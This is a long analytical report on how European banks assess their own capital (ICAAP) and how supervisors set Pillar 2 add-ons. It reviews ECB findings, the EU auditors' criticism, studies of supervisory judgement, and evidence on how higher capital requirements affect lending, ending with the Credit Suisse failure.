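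Every bank produced a board statement, but at one bank in four nobody on the board had signed it. At some others the signatures seemed to cover only a sentence or a short paragraph. The statements ranged from 3 to 36 pages. Fourteen banks explained their ICAAP's weaknesses, 11 mentioned some without explaining them, and 12 mentioned none. The last group probably had weaknesses to report, given how many banks had poor risk data. Many statements therefore seem to have left out what the boards most needed to discuss.

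Most banks explained how they used economic capital to monitor whether they had enough capital (27 of 37) and to divide capital among their businesses (20). Far fewer explained how it affected strategic decisions (8), managers' bonuses (7) or prices (6). Some banks may have used it in these ways without saying so, but probably not many, since a bank that let economic capital affect bonuses would have had good reason to tell its supervisor.

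About a third of the templates were late or contained errors that simple checks could catch. Some had blank cells or implausible figures, and others contradicted the capital figures in the bank's regular reports. A manager who used these numbers every month would probably have noticed. When the ECB inspected banks' own credit risk models, it also found faults in the data at every bank it investigated. This evidence is stronger than the questionnaire because inspectors saw the systems themselves. The ECB also warned that banks' data practices are especially likely to be worse than their documents describe.

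The ECB had expected banks to assess their capital from the economic perspective since January 2016, but three years later fewer than half had done so in any detail. Almost half used the regulators' formulas unchanged for at least one type of risk, which defeats the purpose of an assessment meant to catch what those formulas miss.

Banks were also generous when they counted the capital available to cover their risks. On average, their figure was 16% higher than their CET1 capital. About half included Additional Tier 1 instruments, and only one in ten of those gave any justification. A third even included Tier 2 debt.

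For the invented bank, a figure 16% above its CET1 would be €6.4 billion. The more careful count in the section on the ICAAP gave €5.1 billion, slightly less than the bank's €5.2 billion of risks before diversification. With €6.4 billion, the bank would cover those risks in full, and there would be no reason to argue about the diversification benefit.

Banks' CET1 ratios fell by an average of 3.3 percentage points in their worst internal stress scenarios. In the EBA's 2018 stress test, the same banks' ratios fell by an average of 4.8 points. For a bank with €50 billion of risk-weighted assets, the difference of 1.5 points is €750 million of capital. Only about one bank in ten had chosen a scenario that hurt it more than the EBA's did, even though the EBA used the same scenario for every bank and each bank's own scenarios should have targeted its particular weaknesses.

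This is the best quantitative evidence that banks assess themselves leniently, because it compares two figures for the same banks. But the EBA made banks assume that their balance sheets would stay the same, while their own plans could assume changes, so part of the gap may come from that rule. Rescue measures such as asset sales don't explain the gap, since the ECB used results from before those measures. At one bank, the ratio was higher at the end of the crisis than at the start.

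Banks seldom acted on the results. A third fell below their own management buffer in at least one scenario, but only a few worked out what they might do about it. At some banks, the risks measured from the economic perspective approached or exceeded the available capital under stress, and none of these banks recorded action in response.

### The experts' report of 2023

The outside experts who reviewed the SREP in 2023 heard that the ICAAP had become an exercise defined by the supervisor. They advised the ECB to give it a smaller part in setting capital, and the ECB did so when it revised its method for setting the P2R. The claim they heard was opinion, and people who work in or around banks have reasons to complain about supervisors' demands. But it fits the ECB's finding that some banks copied phrases from the guide, and it explains why large banks with well-paid risk departments would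 hand in work like this, which the counts alone don't explain.

### How a self-assessment turns into a form

A bank writes its ICAAP for the supervisors who decide how much capital it must hold. Under the old method for setting the P2R, the effect of this was quite subtle. In the earlier example, the bank's own figures affected how the team divided the starting amount of €1,125 million, but not its size. Even so, being frank about a single risk could raise the bank's capital requirement.

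Suppose the invented bank realises that its concentration risk is €800 million instead of €500 million, and reports the higher figure. Its share of the starting amount rises from €402 million to €529 million, and the amounts for the other three risks shrink. The team then compares the bank with its peers, and the amounts for interest-rate, business and pension risk now look too low. If the team restores them to their old level, the total comes to about €1,250 million, so the bank has raised its own requirement by more than €125 million by correcting one figure.

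The same bank could have left the figure at €500 million with little risk, because a one-in-a-thousand-year loss can't be checked against experience. Nobody has to lie to keep the figure there. An analyst choosing between two defensible correlations knows which one will lead to fewer meetings, and so does the manager who reviews the choice. Banks have a similar incentive not to admit weaknesses. A bank that describes a fault in its controls helps supervisors justify a worse governance score, and if it says nothing, they may never raise the fault.

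A supervisor's guide affects the format of banks' assessments. The ECB leaves the method open, but a bank that wants to avoid trouble will cover every heading in the guide and use the guide's wording. Supervisors also have to compare more than a hundred banks, which is much easier if they all send the same template. Each request for comparable information is reasonable, but together these requests encourage banks to do the same things.

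Reverse stress tests are a good example. The bank picks a bad outcome and works back to what could cause it, so the most important choice is the outcome. At least 22 of the 37 banks started from a breach of their binding capital requirement. A bank can take that requirement from the supervisor's letter without examining its own business. The ECB pointed out that a bank's business may stop being viable well before such a breach, for example when investors no longer trust it. Northern Rock got into difficulty while it was still reporting a healthy capital ratio.

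Outside suppliers add to the similarity. One bank in four used bought-in models to measure its risks, mostly credit risk, and the ECB found that not all of them could show that they had made the model their own. Consultants also have an incentive to reuse a document that one supervisor has already accepted. Hiring a consultant makes sense for a small bank, since the consultant knows what supervisors look for, but the bank's own staff then do less of the thinking that the exercise is meant to prompt. AI developers and other firms that write risk assessments for their regulator face much the same pressures.

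### What banks gained from writing it

Supporters of the ICAAP can reply that even filling in a form makes people look for the answers. A bank that has to list its hidden losses must find out what they are, and someone on the board may ask why they are so large. The bank also needs a system that can add up its exposure to one industry before it can report the total. On this view, many banks in 2019 were still learning, and their poor results reflect where they had started more than the method itself.

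The ECB's comparison with 2015 gives this some support, although the sample was different. In 2015 a third of banks ran stress tests that looked only one year ahead, and by 2019 three years had become standard. Many banks had switched from testing whether their capital would repay creditors after a failure to testing whether it would keep them in business. The average fall in the CET1 ratio in banks' own scenarios had grown from 3.0 to 3.3 percentage points. The statements that boards sign had also improved since 2017.

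These changes were measured, but the ECB had asked for most of them, so a bank that only wanted to satisfy its supervisor would have made them too. A three-year plan is better than a one-year plan whatever the bank's motive. The small change in severity is less encouraging, because severity depends on a bank's willingness to test itself harshly.

Banks' own figures are also too varied to be mere copies. Under the Pillar 1 formulas, with interest-rate risk added for comparison, credit risk made up between 65% and 87% of the total at most banks. In their own assessments the range was 35% to 84%. Total risk came to 27% more than the Pillar 1 minimum on average, leaving out the extreme cases, so banks were not simply reporting the lowest figure they could. (The largest banks, those of global importance, did report 11% less than the minimum.)

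Some of this variety must reflect real differences between banks, because a lender to shipping companies and a savings bank have different risks. But errors can also lead two banks with similar loans to report very different figures. The ECB warned that the templates contained severe data problems, and its supervisors found material faults in half of the risk calculations they examined. Outsiders can't tell from the published numbers whether a difference comes from risk or from error.

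Some banks did use the process. One reviewed quarterly, instead of once a year, which risks had become material. Another showed its board, risk by risk, how losses from the economic perspective would affect its capital ratio in each scenario. Some had rules for reporting certain risks more often in a crisis. The ECB presented these as examples of good practice without saying how many banks did the same, so they don't show how common such use was.

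It is harder to establish whether better assessments made banks safer. The ECB wrote in 2020 that it was convinced good ICAAPs help banks get through crises, but it had reached the study's conclusions before the pandemic began. Researchers could test this by comparing later losses at similar banks that had received good and bad ICAAP ratings from supervisors. The pandemic would be a poor period for this test because governments everywhere supported borrowers.

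The new method for setting the P2R offers another test. Since a bank's figures no longer feed directly into its requirement, it has less reason to keep them low. If banks used to understate their figures, the totals they report should rise over the next few years, even at banks whose business has hardly changed. Supervisors could also track the quality of the assessments. A poor ICAAP can still count against a bank through its scores, but a bank that produced its figures only for the capital calculation now has less reason to prepare them carefully.

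## Whether different supervisors reach the same judgement

Under the new method, the Pillar 2 Requirement (P2R) depends mainly on what supervisors think of the bank. Nobody can check directly whether another team would have asked the bank for the same amount of capital, because no bank has two teams reviewing it independently. The evidence is therefore indirect, and the oldest of it compares countries.

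### How national supervisors differed

Until November 2014, when the ECB took over supervision of the largest euro-area banks, each national authority reviewed its own banks. European law let them demand extra capital but left open what it was for. Italy gave its largest banks non-binding targets. Another country used Pillar 2 to correct the risk weights on a whole class of loans. The Basel Committee's 2019 survey of supervisors describes this case without naming the country, but the dates and figures match Sweden's.

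Swedish banks had been allowed to use their own models since 2007, and by 2014 many of the largest had an average risk weight of about 5% on their mortgages. The supervisor set a floor of 15% in May 2013 and raised it to 25% a year later. For a bank with €10 billion of mortgages, the minimum capital is €40 million at a weight of 5%, €120 million at 15% and €200 million at 25%. A similar bank in a country without a floor could have held a fifth as much capital against the same kind of loans.

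The floor applied only to banks under that supervisor, so it also affected competition. In 2018 the authority became concerned that lenders in the same mortgage market might face different requirements. It moved the floor into Pillar 1 and asked neighbouring countries to apply it to their own banks' branches in that market.

The size of the add-ons elsewhere in Europe before 2014 is hard to establish. Even in 2019, most supervisors in the survey did not publish individual banks' figures, and most did not let the banks publish them either. Where banks could choose whether to publish, the others tended to follow once one did, because investors expected it.

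The survey found that all supervisors look at a bank's risk management, use its ICAAP and rely on judgement. They differ more in how they use the results. Some set an amount of capital for each risk, while others consider the bank as a whole. One country, apparently the United States, has no explicit binding add-on, but its supervisors can still order a bank to hold more capital. Only a few supervisors set a separate add-on for concentration risk, and one of them calculates it entirely by formula.

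The same add-on can also have different effects depending on the authority. Under the European rules, the invented bank faces payout limits when its CET1 ratio falls below 9.77%. One authority in the survey leaves the binding add-on out of that calculation, so its limits would start at 8.5%. At 9%, the bank would face payout limits under the European rules but not under that authority.

Supervisors differ in a similar way over non-binding guidance. Most let banks meet it with capital they already hold for their buffers. Under such a rule, the invented bank's buffers would cover its guidance of 1.1%. In the euro area, guidance comes on top of the buffers, so the bank would need another €550 million of CET1.

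The Committee concluded that outcomes across countries were "directionally similar". This is a weak claim, because a supervisor that adds 0.5% of risk-weighted assets (RWA) for a badly run bank and one that adds 3% have both moved in the same direction. The survey gives no comparable figures for the size of add-ons, and supervisors wrote it about their own practices.

### Common guidelines and a second opinion

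The European Banking Authority (EBA) published common guidelines for the supervisory review and evaluation process (SREP) in 2014 so that supervisors across the EU would follow the same steps. It has revised them several times, and the 2026 version applies from 1 January 2027. The guidelines set out the review's four elements and its scores from 1 to 4. The EBA also reports on how far national practice has converged. These reports can show whether two authorities follow the same procedure, but not whether they would reach the same result for the same bank.

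Supervisors can also read the same guideline differently. Under the 2022 version, supervisors were to use their own judgement, comparisons between banks, and a bank's ICAAP calculations if these were at least partly reliable. EU auditors questioned whether the ECB's method gave the ICAAP the role the guidelines intended. The ECB (2023) replied that the ICAAP was a key input but not necessarily the starting point, and that the EBA had no outstanding complaints about the ECB's method.

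The ECB keeps its supervisors' judgements consistent largely by limiting their discretion and comparing banks with one another. When it introduced its common method in 2015, a supervisory team could improve a bank's automatic score by at most one grade but worsen it by up to two.

The separate unit that compares the teams' results has existed since 2022, and the ECB calls it a second line of defence. Suppose a team gives a bank a 2 for its credit risk controls while the bank still has eight serious open findings about its lending. The unit compares control scores with open findings, so it would notice the mismatch and ask the team to explain it. The process includes a way to handle disagreement, which matters because the team may know something that the scores and findings don't show.

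### What the EU's auditors found

In May 2023 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, reported on how the ECB supervises credit risk. An auditor told Il Sole 24 Ore that they chose credit risk, one of the most important risks, because the whole SREP was too large to examine. They looked at the 2021 review and a sample of ten banks with many bad loans. According to the Court's *ECB supervision of banks' credit risk needs improvement*, the main finding was that riskier banks did not face proportionately higher capital requirements.

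Part of the reason was how supervisors used the ranges in the old method. A bank's score set a range of possible requirements, and the team picked a figure within it. According to *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023), a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, supervisors gave the riskiest banks figures at the bottom of their ranges.

Suppose, using invented ranges, that a score of 3 allowed a P2R between 2.0% and 3.0%, and a score of 4 allowed one between 2.75% and 4.0%. If supervisors chose the middle of each range, the P2R of a bank scoring 4 would be 0.88 percentage points higher than that of a bank scoring 3. If they chose the bottom of the range for the bank scoring 4 and the middle for the other, the difference would be 0.25 points. For banks with €50 billion of RWA, the difference in required capital would be about €440 million in the first case and €125 million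 in the second.

Supervisors may have done this because weak banks find it hardest to raise new capital, and a higher requirement brings them closer to the level at which the law limits their payouts. That could frighten investors and weaken the banks further. But if supervisors always reason this way, the requirement is least reliable for the weakest banks, which need it most.

The ECB replied that constant proportionate increases in capital requirements may not always be justified, because it also orders weak banks to fix specific problems, which can work better. The 2025 review partly supports this. Banks with a score of 3- received an average of six such measures, while most types of bank averaged between two and four. Banks with a score of 4 received fewer than six, which the ECB attributed to the intensive supervision they were already under. These figures show that supervisors do more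 about weak banks, but they don't show that the measures make up for the missing capital.

The auditors and the ECB also disagreed about old bad loans. The ECB had given the banks with the most uncovered bad loans more time to meet its expectations. The auditors considered this unequal treatment, but the ECB said it treated banks in the same situation equally. It pointed out that bad loans, which stood at €866 billion in early 2017, had fallen by 48% by the end of 2020. The extra time therefore didn't stop banks from cleaning up, but the fall doesn't show how much of the improvement the policy caused or whether stricter deadlines would have worked faster.

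The Cyprus Mail reports that nine of 22 national supervisors were short of staff. The ECB acknowledged that in 2021 it could not staff 10% of one group of priority investigations and 26% of another. National authorities supply most of the staff for on-site work, and the ECB has no formal power to make them send the people they have promised. These shortages affect consistency because, if inspectors visit one bank and not another, the first bank's score reflects what they found in its loan files, while the second bank's score depends more on its own reports.

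The ECB accepted six of the auditors' nine detailed recommendations in full and rejected one, on how it sets the budget and staff numbers for supervision. It partly accepted the other two, on setting the Pillar 2 requirement (P2R) risk by risk and explaining it to banks. It argued that putting a precise figure on every risk could create "a false sense of precision". It also agreed that the review took too long, and has since brought its decisions forward. Paperjam reported that the auditors also wanted the ECB to publish its method for setting the P2R.

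The ECB's method for the 2026 review sets a capital amount for each relevant risk, which is close to what the auditors had asked for. This should make it harder to hide leniency towards a weak bank in a single overall figure. But each amount still depends on judgement, so a team could be lenient in setting several of them.

### How much of a score is judgement

*The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements*, by the economists Bobeică and Oprică, measures how much judgement goes into the ECB's confidential scores, using the nine reviews from 2016 to 2024. The overall score starts as the simple average of the four element scores. Bobeică and Oprică subtracted this average from the final score and treated the difference as supervisors' judgement. On average, judgement accounted for 41% of the change when a bank's score improved and 47% when it worsened. The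 true share is larger, because the element scores also contain judgement.

They then looked for patterns in how judgement changed from year to year. Supervisors as a group gave each element less weight than the automatic score does, and counted credit risk a second time:

| Component | Weight in the automatic score | Average adjustment | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business model | 0.25 | –0.15 | 0.10 |
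| Governance | 0.25 | –0.08 | 0.17 |
| Capital | 0.25 | –0.09 | 0.16 |
| Liquidity | 0.25 | –0.18 | 0.07 |
| Credit risk, counted directly | 0 | +0.11 | 0.11 |

If a bank's liquidity score worsens from 2 to 3, its automatic score rises by 0.25, but its final score rises by only about 0.07 on average. Credit risk gets extra weight, which makes sense because a bank can fail through bad loans even if everything else is in order, and a simple average would hide this. Since 2021, credit risk has counted for more when a score worsened than when it improved. The study found little sign that supervisors adjust scores differently for large and small banks.

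The smaller weights could reflect inertia as well as careful smoothing, and the study's method can't separate the two. Most banks keep the same overall score from one year to the next. If a bank's liquidity score worsens and its team leaves the overall score alone, the study records a judgement of –0.25, whether the team thought hard about liquidity or simply kept last year's score. The study also counts rounding as judgement, since the final score has only eight possible values.

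Common factors, such as the bank's other scores, its financial ratios and the economy, explained only 20% to 30% of the changes in judgement and about 30% of the changes in the P2R. The rest was specific to the bank. Some of it must reflect information that judgement is meant to capture, such as a team's knowledge that the chief risk officer has just resigned. Some may reflect differences between teams that have nothing to do with the bank. Bobeică and Oprică don't separate the two, but they conclude that the size of the bank-specific part makes the second line of defence important. Their main method also compares each bank with itself a year earlier, so it would not detect a team that was always half a grade too strict.

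The study also found that, since 2021, a worsening of one full grade in a bank's overall score has been associated with an increase of about 0.31 percentage points in its P2R. A small step, such as from 3+ to 3, is about a third of a grade, so for the invented bank it would mean roughly €50 million more capital. For the years before 2021, the study found no reliable link between changes in the overall score and changes in the P2R, although banks with worse scores tended to have higher requirements.

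The closest thing to a direct test of consistency is a bank changing supervisor. The ECB supervises banks with more than €30 billion of assets, and some smaller ones that are important to their country or do a lot of cross-border business. National authorities supervise the rest under ECB oversight (ECB, 2026). These banks hold about 18% of banking assets in the participating countries. When a bank grows from €29 billion to €31 billion, it moves to the ECB with much the same loans and managers. If its score or add-on jumped in the next review, that would suggest the two supervisors judge differently. Fast growth is itself a risk, though, and could also explain a jump. Few banks cross the threshold in any year, so researchers would need many years of data.

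### Why add-ons have moved closer together

The range of Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) add-ons narrowed for 2026, with the middle half of banks between 1.1% and 1.4%. The range of total Pillar 2 requirements narrowed too, so the cause isn't the 2021 rule on which types of capital banks can use to meet them.

Part of the narrowing probably reflects changes in the banks themselves, since the scores of the weakest and the stronger banks moved closer together in 2025. The second line of defence, which started in 2022, may also have removed unjustified differences.

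But comparison also gives supervisors a reason to avoid unusual figures. A team that proposes a P2R of 3.5% has to defend it to the bank, which may go to court, and to colleagues who can see that similar banks have 2.25%. It would face fewer questions if it proposed 2.25%, even if its bank were much riskier than the others. The bank's analysts had a similar incentive when they chose a correlation for the ICAAP.

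Supervisors are right to move their judgements some way towards the average, because they make mistakes. Suppose that the capital a bank really needs typically differs from the average for similar banks by 0.3 points, and that a team's estimate of this difference is also typically wrong by 0.3 points. Giving every bank the average would then produce a typical error of 0.3 points, and so would relying entirely on the team's estimate. Going halfway from the average to the estimate would reduce the typical error to 0.21 points, provided that the team's mistakes are unrelated to how unusual the bank is.

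Now suppose that the team's estimates are typically wrong by only 0.15 points. If it trusts them completely, it is off by 0.15, and if it keeps only half of the estimated difference, it is off by 0.17. Keeping half now makes the requirement less accurate. In general, the best share of the estimated difference to keep is s² / (s² + n²), where s is the typical real difference between banks and n is the typical error. This gives half in the first case and 80% in the second. Whether the narrowing is good therefore depends on how large supervisors' errors are, and no published study measures them.

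Strict rules would remove the differences between teams, but a mistake in a formula affects every bank. If the formula underestimates the risk of commercial property, every bank with a lot of it will be short of capital at the same time. Separate teams make different mistakes, and some teams will be too strict. The ECB's central priorities and comparisons help teams notice what they would have missed alone, but can also lead every team to miss the same thing.

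The range for the middle half of banks also leaves out the banks with the highest add-ons, which probably include many of the weakest. The auditors' finding concerned weak banks, where timid supervision would do the most harm. About a quarter of banks still scored 3 or worse in 2025, so supervisors still saw large differences in risk.

The ECB could measure supervisors' errors by giving several teams the same anonymised bank file and comparing their scores and proposed add-ons. If the answers varied widely, the pull towards the average would be justified. If the teams largely agreed but their real add-ons were closer together than their proposals, the comparison process would be removing information. The first reviews under the new method will also provide some evidence, because a team can now raise the amount for one risk without changing the bank's overall score. If differences between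 banks had been lost in the overall figure, the range of add-ons should widen again.

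## Whether add-ons change lending and risk-taking

Economists can use the differences between supervisors that worried the EU's auditors to study how capital requirements affect lending. If a rule raises every bank's requirement on the same day and lending then falls, the cause could be the rule, a recession or weak demand for loans. A bank-specific add-on raises the requirement at one bank but not at a competitor, so economists can compare the two banks in the same quarter and the same economy. They can repeat the comparison each time a supervisor changes another bank's add-on.

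Comparing banks whose add-ons rose with other banks is misleading if supervisors raise requirements at banks that are already in trouble. Suppose a bank has made bad loans to property developers. Its supervisor raises its requirement by one percentage point, and its lending shrinks by 5% over the next year. The bank might have cut its lending anyway, because it had losses to absorb. The more closely supervisors match add-ons to risk, as the law requires, the harder it is to separate the effect of an add-on from the effect of the problems that led to it.

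### British banks before the crisis

Evidence from Britain before 2008 comes closest to avoiding this problem. Long before Pillar 2 existed, British supervisors gave each bank its own minimum capital ratio, called a trigger ratio. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, studied these ratios from 1998 to 2007. In their data, the ratios averaged 10.8% of risk-weighted assets, ranged from 8% to 23%, and changed 132 times.

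When the FSA, Northern Rock's supervisor, reviewed banks, it looked mainly at their organisation, systems and reporting procedures. Its teams did not have to analyse a bank's growth or its reliance on wholesale funding. Changes in a bank's capital requirement therefore had little to do with its loans, and Aiyar and colleagues could not predict them from the bank's past, current or future loan write-offs. This made the changes a good natural experiment, but it also meant that the requirements protected depositors poorly. The average requirement fell from a high of 11.2% in 2003 to a low of 10.2% in 2007, the year of the run on Northern Rock.

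The economists related each bank's growth in lending to non-financial companies to changes in its requirement over the current and previous three quarters. They controlled for demand using employment growth in 14 sectors, weighted by each sector's share of the bank's lending, because a bank that lends mostly to builders will lend less when building work declines.

Raising a bank's capital requirement by one percentage point reduced growth in its company loans by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points. For example, growth of 10% would have fallen to between 2% and 4.3%.

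Arithmetic makes this range plausible. A bank with capital of 15% of RWA has to shrink its RWA by 6.25% to reach 16% without raising capital. Aiyar and colleagues found no significant link between changes in a bank's requirement and changes in its amount of capital, so banks seem to have adjusted mostly by shrinking. They say they can't completely rule out another cause.

Some borrowers went elsewhere. Foreign banks in Britain operated either through subsidiaries, which are separate companies under British supervision, or through branches, which followed their home country's rules and usually had a minimum of 8%. When regulated banks' loan growth fell by one point because of higher requirements, branches' loan growth rose by about three points. But the average branch lent only £0.63 billion, against £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank, and there were 173 branches and 104 regulated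 banks:

share replaced = 3.0 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) ≈ 0.33

Branches therefore offset about a third of the reduction. This probably understates the total leak, because companies could also borrow from banks abroad or sell bonds. The leak matters if the supervisor wants to slow lending in the whole economy, but not if the aim is to protect one bank's creditors.

### Different loans, and what the estimates mean in euros

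Bridges, Gregory and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of capital requirements on bank lending*, studied 53 banking groups over a longer period, 1990 to 2011. They measured flows of new lending, because the stock of loans also changes when a bank writes off a loan or exchange rates move. A write-off reduces both a bank's loans and its capital, so data on stocks can show a link between the two even when the bank has not decided to lend less.

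After an increase of one point in the requirement, banks cut commercial property lending most and household lending least. The table applies the estimates for the first year to an invented bank with €10 billion of loans, divided in the same proportions as British lending in 2011:

| Type of loan | Amount (€m) | Reduction in first-year growth (points) | Lending lost (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured loans to households, mainly mortgages | 6,500 | 0.94 | 61 |
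| Unsecured loans to households | 800 | 0.68 | 5 |
| Commercial property | 1,100 | 8.07 | 89 |
| Other companies | 1,600 | 3.86 | 62 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2.17 | 217 |

Commercial property makes up 11% of this bank's loans but about 40% of the reduction in lending. The estimate for unsecured loans is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Bridges and colleagues estimate that lending falls by about 3.5% in total over three years, or €350 million for this bank.

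A one-point increase is much larger than most changes in the euro area. Bobeică and Oprică linked a full-grade worsening in a bank's score to an increase of 0.31 points. If the effect on lending is proportional, an increase of that size would mean the bank lends about €110 million less after three years. That is noticeable, but the bank would still have €9.89 billion of loans.

Francis and Osborne's 2009 study of British banks from 1996 to 2007, which Bridges and colleagues summarise, gives a smaller estimate. It puts the effect of a one-point increase at 0.8% of lending after one year, or €80 million for the invented bank.

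The two 2014 studies agree less about company lending than they appear to. The last two rows of the table add up to a reduction of 5.6%, just below the range that Aiyar and colleagues found in data that end in 2007. But when Bridges and colleagues left out their data from 2008 onwards, the effects on company lending became weaker, and the effect on companies outside property was no longer significant.

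The difference may come from how the studies define a bank. Bridges and colleagues combined all the banks in a group, while Aiyar and colleagues treated each one separately. If a foreign bank moves loans from its British subsidiary to its British branch, the subsidiary's lending falls but the group's may not change. Preliminary work by Aiyar and colleagues suggested that some groups did this.

Bridges and colleagues also counted a result as significant if its 68% confidence interval excluded zero, a looser standard than the 90% or 95% that many economists would use.

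### Belgium and Denmark

A credit register allows a better test of whether weak demand explains a fall in lending, because it records how much each company borrows from each bank. If a brewery borrows from two banks and only one of them faces a higher requirement, the brewery's need for money is the same at both, so weak demand is unlikely to explain why only that bank cuts its loan.

*Bank Capital (Requirements) and Credit Supply* (De Jonghe, Dewachter and Ongena, 2016) uses Belgium's credit register to study the Pillar 2 decisions that the National Bank of Belgium made between 2011 and 2014. Each decision set a CET1 requirement that applied from the following January. The requirements averaged 11.2% of RWA, and banks' CET1 ratios averaged 14.9%.

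Banks cut credit to companies sharply when their required and actual capital ratios rose together. Some companies got smaller loans and others got none. Banks also cut mortgages and holdings of securities, and lent more to other banks. Smaller, riskier and less profitable banks reduced credit most, and the cuts mainly affected large companies, risky companies and companies that had been paying low interest rates.

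The register accounts for differences in demand, but banks with higher requirements were probably weaker to begin with, because the Belgian supervisors based their decisions on risk scores, stress tests and each bank's ICAAP. De Jonghe and colleagues controlled for size, profitability and provisions, but a supervisor may know things about a bank that its accounts don't show. The British requirements depended little on loan quality, but economists could measure demand only roughly. Because the two countries' data have different weaknesses, the fall in lending in both is better evidence than a fall in either alone.

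Danish banks responded somewhat differently. *Time-varying capital requirements and disclosure rules*, by Imbierowicz, Kragh and Rangvid, uses the regulator's confidential data on every bank in the country. Banks whose requirement rose had higher capital ratios afterward, mainly because they held safer assets. Banks whose requirement fell lent more to companies, but they also had less Tier 1 capital and more debt.

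The published study found no difference between public and confidential requirements, so the Danish data give little support to the idea that publishing an add-on makes it work better. *Time-varying Capital Requirements and Disclosure Rules*, an earlier working paper by the same economists, had reported a stronger reaction when requirements were public. It had also reported a modest reduction in lending.

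### How long the effect lasts

Bridges and colleagues estimate that loan growth mostly returns to normal within three years. Total lending stays below where it would have been, because the bank grows at its old pace from a lower starting point. The hypothetical bank's lending would remain €350 million lower.

The exception is commercial property, where the main estimate is that loan growth stays 1.3 percentage points lower in every quarter. That would leave a bank's commercial property loans about 40% smaller after ten years than they would otherwise have been. Bridges and colleagues put little weight on this result because it disappears in pre-crisis data and seems to come from cases where requirements were falling. Nobody has followed banks for long enough after a single increase to settle whether growth stays lower.

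The effect of an add-on on lending also depends on the state of the economy. Using British regulatory data, Bahaj and Malherbe found that banks respond to a higher requirement mainly by cutting lending when they expect low returns, and by raising capital when they expect high ones. Bridges and colleagues found that banks initially cut commercial property lending by 4.6 percentage points when the economy was producing below its capacity, compared with 1.8 points at other times. Add-ons therefore seem to reduce lending most in a downturn, when supervisors are also most likely to find problems.

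### How much capital banks add

A higher requirement need not raise capital by the same amount, because most banks hold more than they have to and can let the gap shrink. Albertazzi, Ponte Marques and colleagues (2025) found in *The impact of capital requirements on bank capital*, an ECB working paper, that banks offset about half of an increase this way instead of raising new equity. The offset was larger at banks with weak balance sheets, especially those with many bad loans.

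The invented bank from earlier has €50 billion of RWA, a CET1 ratio of 11% and a binding line of 9.77%. If that line rises by one point and the bank behaves like the average bank, its ratio rises to 11.5% and its room above the line shrinks from 1.23 points to 0.73. It then has €250 million more capital relative to its risks, instead of the €500 million the supervisor might have expected, and is closer to the level at which the law limits its payouts.

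Bridges and colleagues estimate that British banks' capital ratios rose by 0.4 points in the first year after a one-point increase in requirements and by 0.95 points after three years, which restored nearly all of the gap between the two. The euro-area result may differ because euro-area banks have more spare capital, or because rebuilding takes longer than the ECB economists could observe, in which case both results could be right.

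The evidence is also mixed on whether banks with little spare capital cut lending more than others when requirements rise. Bridges and colleagues found that banks with less than 1.5 percentage points to spare reacted more strongly at first, except in commercial property lending. Aiyar and colleagues found some evidence of the reverse, and suggested that banks keep little spare capital when they can easily raise more. Supervisors therefore can't predict from a bank's spare capital alone how it will respond.

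The evidence on bank size is no clearer. In Belgium smaller banks cut credit more, and small banks also accounted for most of the British results in Bridges and colleagues' study. But a second paper by Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), *How does credit supply respond to monetary policy and bank minimum capital requirements?*, found that large British banks also cut lending substantially. The question matters for the euro area because the ECB directly supervises mainly large banks.

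### Whether the remaining loans are safer

A bank that lends less may not be taking less risk, because it could cut its safest loans, which earn little, and keep the risky ones. But higher requirements may make shareholders more careful, since they have more of their own money to lose.

Some evidence suggests that banks move to safer assets. Francis and Osborne estimated that risk-weighted assets fell by 1.6% when lending fell by 0.8%, which would mean that banks mostly gave up assets with high risk weights. The Danish banks also reduced the riskiness of their assets, and in Belgium risky firms were among those that lost the most credit.

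All of this depends on how one measures risk. Suppose the bank with €10 billion of loans sells €500 million of loans to unrated companies, which have a risk weight of 100%, and buys ten-year government bonds with a risk weight of zero. Its RWA falls by €500 million, but a one-point rise in interest rates would now cost it about €40 million. Pillar 1 leaves out this risk.

In 2011 the EBA told a group of large European banks to raise their capital ratios. The target was the same for the whole group, unlike an individual add-on, but researchers could compare these banks with similar ones outside it. *Bank Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2018) found that the banks reduced their risk-weighted assets and lending and did not raise more equity. Companies that relied heavily on these banks then invested less and grew more slowly.

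A later paper, *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2020), looked at how the same banks calculated their regulatory capital. The banks had used the freedom in the rules to report more capital without a matching increase in their book equity and without becoming less risky. They did this more in countries where credit was likely to become scarce, so national supervisors may have been lenient to protect lending.

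The EBA had announced a target ratio and a deadline, which gave banks a good reason to look for ways to meet the target through accounting. A team that sets an add-on for one bank can watch how that bank responds and may notice a sudden change in its calculations. Even so, a better ratio is poor evidence that a bank is safer. Economists could use a credit register to compare defaults on the loans a bank made before and after its requirement rose. Until someone does this across many banks, the claim that add-ons make portfolios safer rests mostly on the regulators' own risk weights.

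### Credit Suisse and the limits of capital

None of these studies measured whether banks fixed the fault that had led to the higher requirement. This gap is largest in the British data, because the FSA's reviews concentrated on systems and controls. A bank could have its requirement raised for poor systems, then lend less to companies without improving those systems. A regulator of AI developers would be mainly concerned with how a firm is run, so whether firms fix their faults would matter more to it than the effect on lending.

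Credit Suisse, once Switzerland's second-largest bank, is the best-known case of a supervisor trying to change how a bank was run. FINMA (2023), the Swiss financial supervisor, blamed the bank's failure on poorly executed strategy, repeated scandals and management errors. Clients lost confidence and withdrew so much money that the bank risked immediate insolvency in March 2023, and UBS took it over.

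FINMA had acted against Credit Suisse repeatedly before the bank's rescue. Global Relay's *Swiss regulator calls for more powers after Credit Suisse collapse* lists 43 preliminary investigations, nine reprimands, 16 criminal complaints and 11 enforcement proceedings between 2012 and the rescue. From 2018 to 2022, FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews and recorded 382 points on which the bank had to act. According to Finance Magnates' *Credit Suisse Under Scrutiny*, it also imposed capital and liquidity measures and intervened in governance and pay.

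According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's summary of FINMA's findings, the bank still met its capital and liquidity requirements, but neither buffer stopped the loss of confidence. As at Northern Rock, capital could not supply the cash the bank needed when its clients were all leaving at once.

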